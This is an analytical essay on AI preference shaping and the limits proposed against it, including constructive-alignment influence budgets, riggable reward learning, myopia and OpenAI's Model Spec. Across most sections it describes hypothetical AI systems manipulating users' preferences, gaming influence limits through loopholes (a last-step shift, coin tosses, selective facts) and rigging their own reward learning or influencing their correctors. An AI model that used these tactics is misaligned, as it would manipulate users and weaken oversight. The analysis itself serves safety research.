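The comparison with doing nothing also may exclude very little when doing nothing would be terrible. If humanity would otherwise die in a war, every possible self may prefer almost any world the AI could build, including one where people live as contented pets. Pareto efficiency would exclude that world only if another permitted world were better for at least one self and no worse for the rest. There may be no such world, because every alternative could be worse for the selves who would enjoy being pets and prefer to remain so.

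ParetoUD sometimes permits nothing, because the AI can't do anything that a person's different selves would all accept. Carroll and colleagues suggest that in such cases, developers may need to reconsider whether to build the AI at all.

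## Limits on how an AI may change people

Designers could also let the people who live with the result judge it, but restrict how the AI may change them. The AI would then have to avoid regret within those restrictions. Kanwal and Tran work this out in some detail in *Constructive Alignment*. Their AI works within five limits, which they call meta-preferences even though designers set them. By contrast, Ted the smoker's wish to stop wanting cigarettes was his own.

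### A no-regret test among other rules

One of the limits is reflective endorsement, the cap on how dissatisfied people may be when they look back. With D for a person's dissatisfaction, τ for the whole course of events and θ_T for the person's preferences at the final time T, it requires that

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where ε is the dissatisfaction that designers are willing to tolerate. Suppose they measure dissatisfaction by how much more highly the person ranks the best available revision of events, and set ε to zero. The condition is then the no-regret test for one person.

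An AI can therefore satisfy the no-regret test by preventing regret, for example by showing Bob conspiracy theories the whole time. Kanwal and Tran also count only revisions that are "readily available", and they leave open which parts of the past designers should treat as revisable. If an AI has closed off an alternative so thoroughly that nobody considers it available, wishing for that alternative may not count as dissatisfaction.

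Another limit, inner coherence, might even encourage regret prevention. Kanwal and Tran think people have preferences at several levels, from passing wants to practical goals, a sense of identity and abstract values. The AI must keep the total conflict among these levels over time below a set amount. Suppose Alice wants fast food every day but also values her health, and each day of this conflict counts as one unit. An assistant that helps her resist the food for ninety days adds ninety units, while one that persuades her on the first day to stop caring about her health adds only one. Kanwal and Tran would rather have practical goals give way to deeper commitments, for example when a parent works so hard to support a family that the family suffers. But their formula measures only how much the levels disagree, so an AI can satisfy it by changing either the goal or the commitment.

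### How far an AI may move someone

The limit aimed most directly at preference shaping is bounded influence. Let θₜ be a person's preferences at time t, π the AI's policy, and π₀ a baseline policy used for comparison. The AI's influence at time t is the distance d between the preferences expected under the two policies:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]).

The AI may follow π only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t.

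B is a budget for the AI's total influence, and δ is a cap that applies at each moment.

If designers set these numbers low, the AI can't turn Bob into a devoted conspiracy theorist or get Alice to stop caring about her health. But smaller changes can still remove regret. Suppose a person would value A at 0.55 and B at 0.45 under the baseline, and the AI gives them B because it is cheaper. The table shows the effect of moving value from A to B. Distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the two values.

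| Value moved from A to B | A | B | Regret at getting B | Distance from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None (tie) | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 | None (prefers B) | 0.20 |

A cap of 0.2 permits all of this. If the person had valued A at 0.9 and B at 0.1, reaching a tie would have required a distance of 0.8, which the cap forbids. Bounded influence protects strong preferences much better than close ones, but close preferences can also matter a great deal, as when someone is almost evenly torn about whether to leave a marriage.

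A shift counts against the budget at every step it lasts. Keeping the person 0.2 away from the baseline for 1,000 steps uses 200, so over a long enough period even a small permanent change exceeds any fixed budget. But reflective endorsement depends only on the preferences the person holds at time T, so an AI could leave the person alone until just before then, make the shift at the last step, and use only 0.2. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could instead require endorsement over a period, which would make this strategy use more of the budget.

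Kanwal and Tran intend the cap δ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits how far the person is from the baseline. With a cap of 0.2, an AI may move someone the full 0.2 in one step, and in the next step move them 0.4, to the same distance on the other side of the baseline. Yet it may not move them 0.02 a step in one direction for eleven steps, because they would end up 0.22 from the baseline. To limit speed, designers would have to compare how much the person changes at each step with how much they would have changed under the baseline.

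The cap as written is still useful, because a limit on the rate of change alone would let an AI change people to any extent if it worked slowly enough. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system that learns one person's preferences could gradually shift them in commercially or politically valuable directions while appearing to serve that person's wishes. The paper calls this "preference laundering". Designers who worry about both sudden and gradual influence need both the cap and a rate limit.

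The formula has another gap because it compares averages. Suppose an AI tosses a coin to decide whether to move the person's value for A from 0.55 up to 0.95 or down to 0.15. The average outcome is still 0.55, so the measured influence is zero, although the AI is certain to change the person drastically. Designers could fix this by comparing how likely each set of preferences is under the two policies.

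### What accurate beliefs and open options add

Under the limit that Kanwal and Tran call epistemic integrity, the AI must not be expected to increase the factual error in any belief that influences what people want. In symbols, for each such belief b,

E[error(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(bₜ).

This rule stops Alice's assistant from soothing her by playing down the medical risks, but not from persuading her that the risks aren't worth worrying about, because it covers factual errors and excludes moral disagreement. It also permits Fred's helper to hand over the empty box and say nothing, because Fred already believes the diamond is in box A and his error doesn't grow. Kanwal and Tran say an AI may correct such errors where there is reliable evidence, but they don't require it to.

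Correcting people's errors can also change their preferences. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that mistaken folk theories shape what students want from their education, and that correcting the theories changes those preferences. A strict limit on influence could therefore discourage an AI from telling the truth. Their model reduces the problem by separating beliefs from preferences, so that Fred's desire for a diamond stays the same when he learns which box it is in. But an AI that can observe only his choices sees him switch from always choosing A to always choosing B, which looks like the largest possible change.

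Their remaining limit is that an AI should favour actions that preserve a person's control over their own future when it is unsure what the person wants, or when the person's preferences are unstable or in conflict. Researchers often measure this control by how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. Someone whose choice reliably determines which of four jobs they get has two bits of control (log₂ 4 = 2), but they have none if every choice leads to the same job. This limit counts against the robot that blocks the plates until its partner learns to like fetching onions.

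Prioritizing people's options would not always protect them from preference shaping, because the priority grows with the AI's uncertainty about what they want. An AI that makes someone's wants simple and stable will become more confident about what they are, and will then have less reason to keep alternatives open. Kanwal and Tran partly anticipate this by saying that preserving options includes preserving people's ability to develop new beliefs and preferences. But they give no formula for this limit and leave the size of every tolerance to later research.

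### Learning what people want without steering the answer

An older line of work tries to remove an AI's reason to influence people, instead of limiting how much it may do so. In many designs, an AI learns its goal from people while already acting on what it has learned so far. It might then influence the learning process so that it ends up with a goal that is easy to achieve. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a learning process should have to prevent this.

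Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor, and who will adopt whichever goal a parent recommends. The banker's goal is easier to satisfy and yields 10 points, while the doctor's yields 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get the easier goal by asking the mother. Even if the child loses a point by asking her, the remaining 9 points are better than 1. The researchers call such a process riggable.

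A learning process is *unriggable* if the learner can't change the expected result. Suppose a child chooses a career goal by asking one parent, and each parent is equally likely to give either of two answers, independently of the other. The chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, but when the parents disagree, the goal depends on whom the child asks. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the learner didn't produce. This would be true if the parents were certain to agree, because the child could only discover their shared answer.

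Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable, as with the two independent parents. Armstrong and colleagues showed the difference by training simple agents on a small grid. When the parents' answers were independent, an agent learned to ask the father because he was closer, although the researchers treated the mother's answer as the correct one. By that standard it earned about 2.45 points, while an agent that asked the mother earned 5. In another version, both parents would say "doctor", and an agent learned not to ask. With its goal still undecided, it went for the banker's money, which it valued at 4.9 points, but it earned −0.1 by the doctor's goal.

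Armstrong and colleagues suggest making any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened without the AI. Suppose an AI is told to pursue whatever goal someone will write in an envelope in an hour. It can write the goal itself. If it is instead told to pursue the goal the person would have written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. Applied to people, this approach scores an AI by much the same preferences as the natural-shifts objective, which uses the preferences people would have had without the AI's influence.

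Under this method, the AI no longer gains by changing the standard that scores it, but later work has shown that it may still change people for other reasons, as Derek's assistant does when it pushes him into poetry. The method also makes correction harder. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to make many decisions in advance. They suggest looking for processes that are almost unriggable but easier to correct.

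### No influence at all, or no planning ahead

If removing the incentive isn't enough, designers could forbid the influence itself. Carroll and colleagues propose a constrained real-time objective, under which the AI scores each action by the person's preferences at that moment. It may choose only policies that leave every possible course of the person's preferences exactly as likely as it would be if the AI did nothing:

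P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | doing nothing).

Kanwal and Tran's limits can be read as a looser version of this condition. The strict version excludes the coin toss because it compares whole probability distributions rather than averages. It also prevents the AI from steering Bob toward conspiracy theories or Derek toward poetry.

Requiring an AI to leave people's chances of changing exactly as they would be without it forbids nearly everything the AI could do. If Ted wants to quit smoking and has a 10% chance of losing his craving on his own, the AI must leave that chance at exactly 10%. Even ordinary favours can break the rule, since someone who gets a good piano may come to care more about music. Carroll and colleagues find that doing nothing is the only optimal policy in most of their examples.

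Another proposed objective makes the AI myopic, so that it considers only the next step. A myopic AI has no reason to accept a loss now to make preferences easier to satisfy later, but myopia doesn't stop it from influencing people when the gain is immediate. It doesn't show conspiracy theories to natural Bob, because the first showing scores −100 and the gains come afterwards. But if Bob already believes them, another showing scores +100 at once, so the AI keeps showing them to him.

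A myopic AI also can't plan anything that takes longer than one step, such as teaching someone a difficult subject. It can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. A chatbot has little room for persuasion if each step is a single word, but if a step is a whole reply, it can flatter a reader in the first sentence and benefit from the flattery by the end of the reply.

### The choice of baseline

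Bounded influence and the constrained real-time objective both compare people with what they would have been like otherwise, so designers have to choose that baseline. Kanwal and Tran think the choice depends on the system. The baseline might be minimal intervention for some systems and a human tutor for an AI tutor. That seems sensible, since tutors are meant to change their pupils. But the freedom to choose a baseline also lets designers permit almost any influence, because a persuasive AI looks harmless when compared with something persuasive enough.

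Influence can also accumulate if a developer compares each new version of its assistant only with the one before. Suppose the developer releases a new version every year, and each is allowed to move people by 0.1. Ten versions could then move them by 1.0 without any of them breaking the limit. Designers could avoid this by always comparing with people who have never used an assistant, but such people may become scarce, and those who remain are probably unusual.

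Keswani and colleagues found that people often change their answers about who should get a kidney. They argue that an AI should follow "legitimate" changes in people's moral preferences and might ignore "illegitimate" ones, which requires knowing why the preferences changed. A learning method that tolerates noise may be enough if someone's answers merely fluctuate, but the AI should take account of the change if they have arrived at a more considered view. Limiting an AI's influence on people's preferences also requires knowing why those preferences changed.

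Carroll and colleagues reply that a baseline is still useful for analysing influence, and that designers who can't define one should be even more cautious. The reply is fair, but it leaves open what caution requires of an AI that has no neutral option.

### Harmful preferences and helpful influence

A baseline can be well defined and still leave people badly off. Kanwal and Tran admit that comparing people with how they would develop without intervention isn't enough when their existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. An AI might then have to intervene to preserve people's agency. The programme that made the malnourished women Nussbaum describes in Andhra Pradesh angry changed them greatly from how they would otherwise have been, so a strict limit on such change would have kept them content.

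Kanwal and Tran point out that institutions already shape preferences on purpose. Schools teach fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive. Designers could likewise choose a baseline in which people have had decent schooling, medical care and accurate information, and let the AI move people toward it. But they would be using the baseline as a target and would have to defend their idea of a good upbringing. Designers could instead add a standard that doesn't depend on preferences, such as Nussbaum's list of capabilities. Kanwal and Tran don't say which changes count as improvements. They want designers to state their answer openly so that others can examine it.

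Limits on influence can also prevent an AI from doing the job people want it for. Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots, whose main purpose may be to change their users for the better. Their ParetoUD objective, which permits influence only if all of a person's possible selves prefer it to inaction, was meant to allow such changes, but Kanwal and Tran expect that in practice it would usually recommend doing nothing. They propose stricter requirements for systems with more influence, so a companion that someone talks to every day for years would need many more safeguards than a spelling checker. A superintelligence would then need the strictest limits, although it might also have the most to teach people.

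People disagree about how much of this influence they want. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that takes a position and tries to influence its users, the most disliked trait in the study. Many wanted to make their own decisions, and many feared bias. Some objected to AI with a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others to AI with a "woke/liberal" one, so designers are unlikely to find a baseline that everyone considers neutral.

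Carroll and colleagues think designers face a trade-off. Designers can allow only influence that is clearly good and give up much of what AI could do, or they can decide which influence is acceptable and sometimes be wrong. Carroll and colleagues add that companies build AI systems under economic pressures that often conflict with users' well-being. This is a good reason not to let a developer set its own influence budget, since the developer may profit from a generous one.

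### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. It contains no influence budget, but it addresses manipulation and what people would approve of on reflection. In the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits to not letting anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation, for undermining human autonomy". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared an earlier version with the October 2026 release and found these "red line" principles unchanged.

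This commitment concerns what people use the models for. It clearly covers a government that runs a propaganda campaign with ChatGPT, but it applies less clearly to a model that shifts its users' preferences because its training unintentionally rewarded this. OpenAI's Model Spec comes closer to that case. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, included the aim of not steering users with an agenda. The 2026 version makes human agency one of five central values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

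OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values so they can use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. This creates a risk that a model will act on its own theory of what people want. The passages of the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes criticise a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides" what someone really wants or "what future society should choose". The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. For example, "on reflection a user might regret sending an angry email", so the model can mention this. But it may not act on its prediction of the user's choice as if it were "a decision the user has already made".

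Under the Spec, an AI that predicts regret has a reason to speak up, but it can't act just because it predicts approval. Bob's AI couldn't justify showing him conspiracy theories by predicting that he would come to welcome them. An AI that followed this rule also couldn't carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes based on its own forecast, as Yudkowsky's proposal would require.

The rule protects people less well if the AI can shape the decision itself. Alice's assistant could raise only the considerations that make a healthy diet seem pointless, wait for her to decide, and then do as she asks. It would be acting on a real decision that it had largely produced. To prevent this, the assistant would also have to follow the guidance on honesty and on strengthening users' ability to choose, and someone would have to notice if it selected its facts unfairly. The angry email is a much easier case,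 because the user presumably cared about the relationship before the model said anything. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

The Spec also lets users explicitly override one of its protections, the rule that models should control and communicate side effects, which OpenAI has moved to the "user level". Mowshowitz regrets the move, though he reports that the answer he got from an AI model was that it would make no practical difference. The move could matter if a change in someone's preferences counts as a side effect, because a user who has come to trust an assistant completely may be willing to waive the rule.

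Publishing a rule also doesn't ensure that models follow it. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new ways to train them, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). The company also wants its models to support human oversight and accept correction. If a model learns its goals from those corrections while it is in use, Armstrong and colleagues' warning applies, and the model may have a reason to influence the people who correct it.
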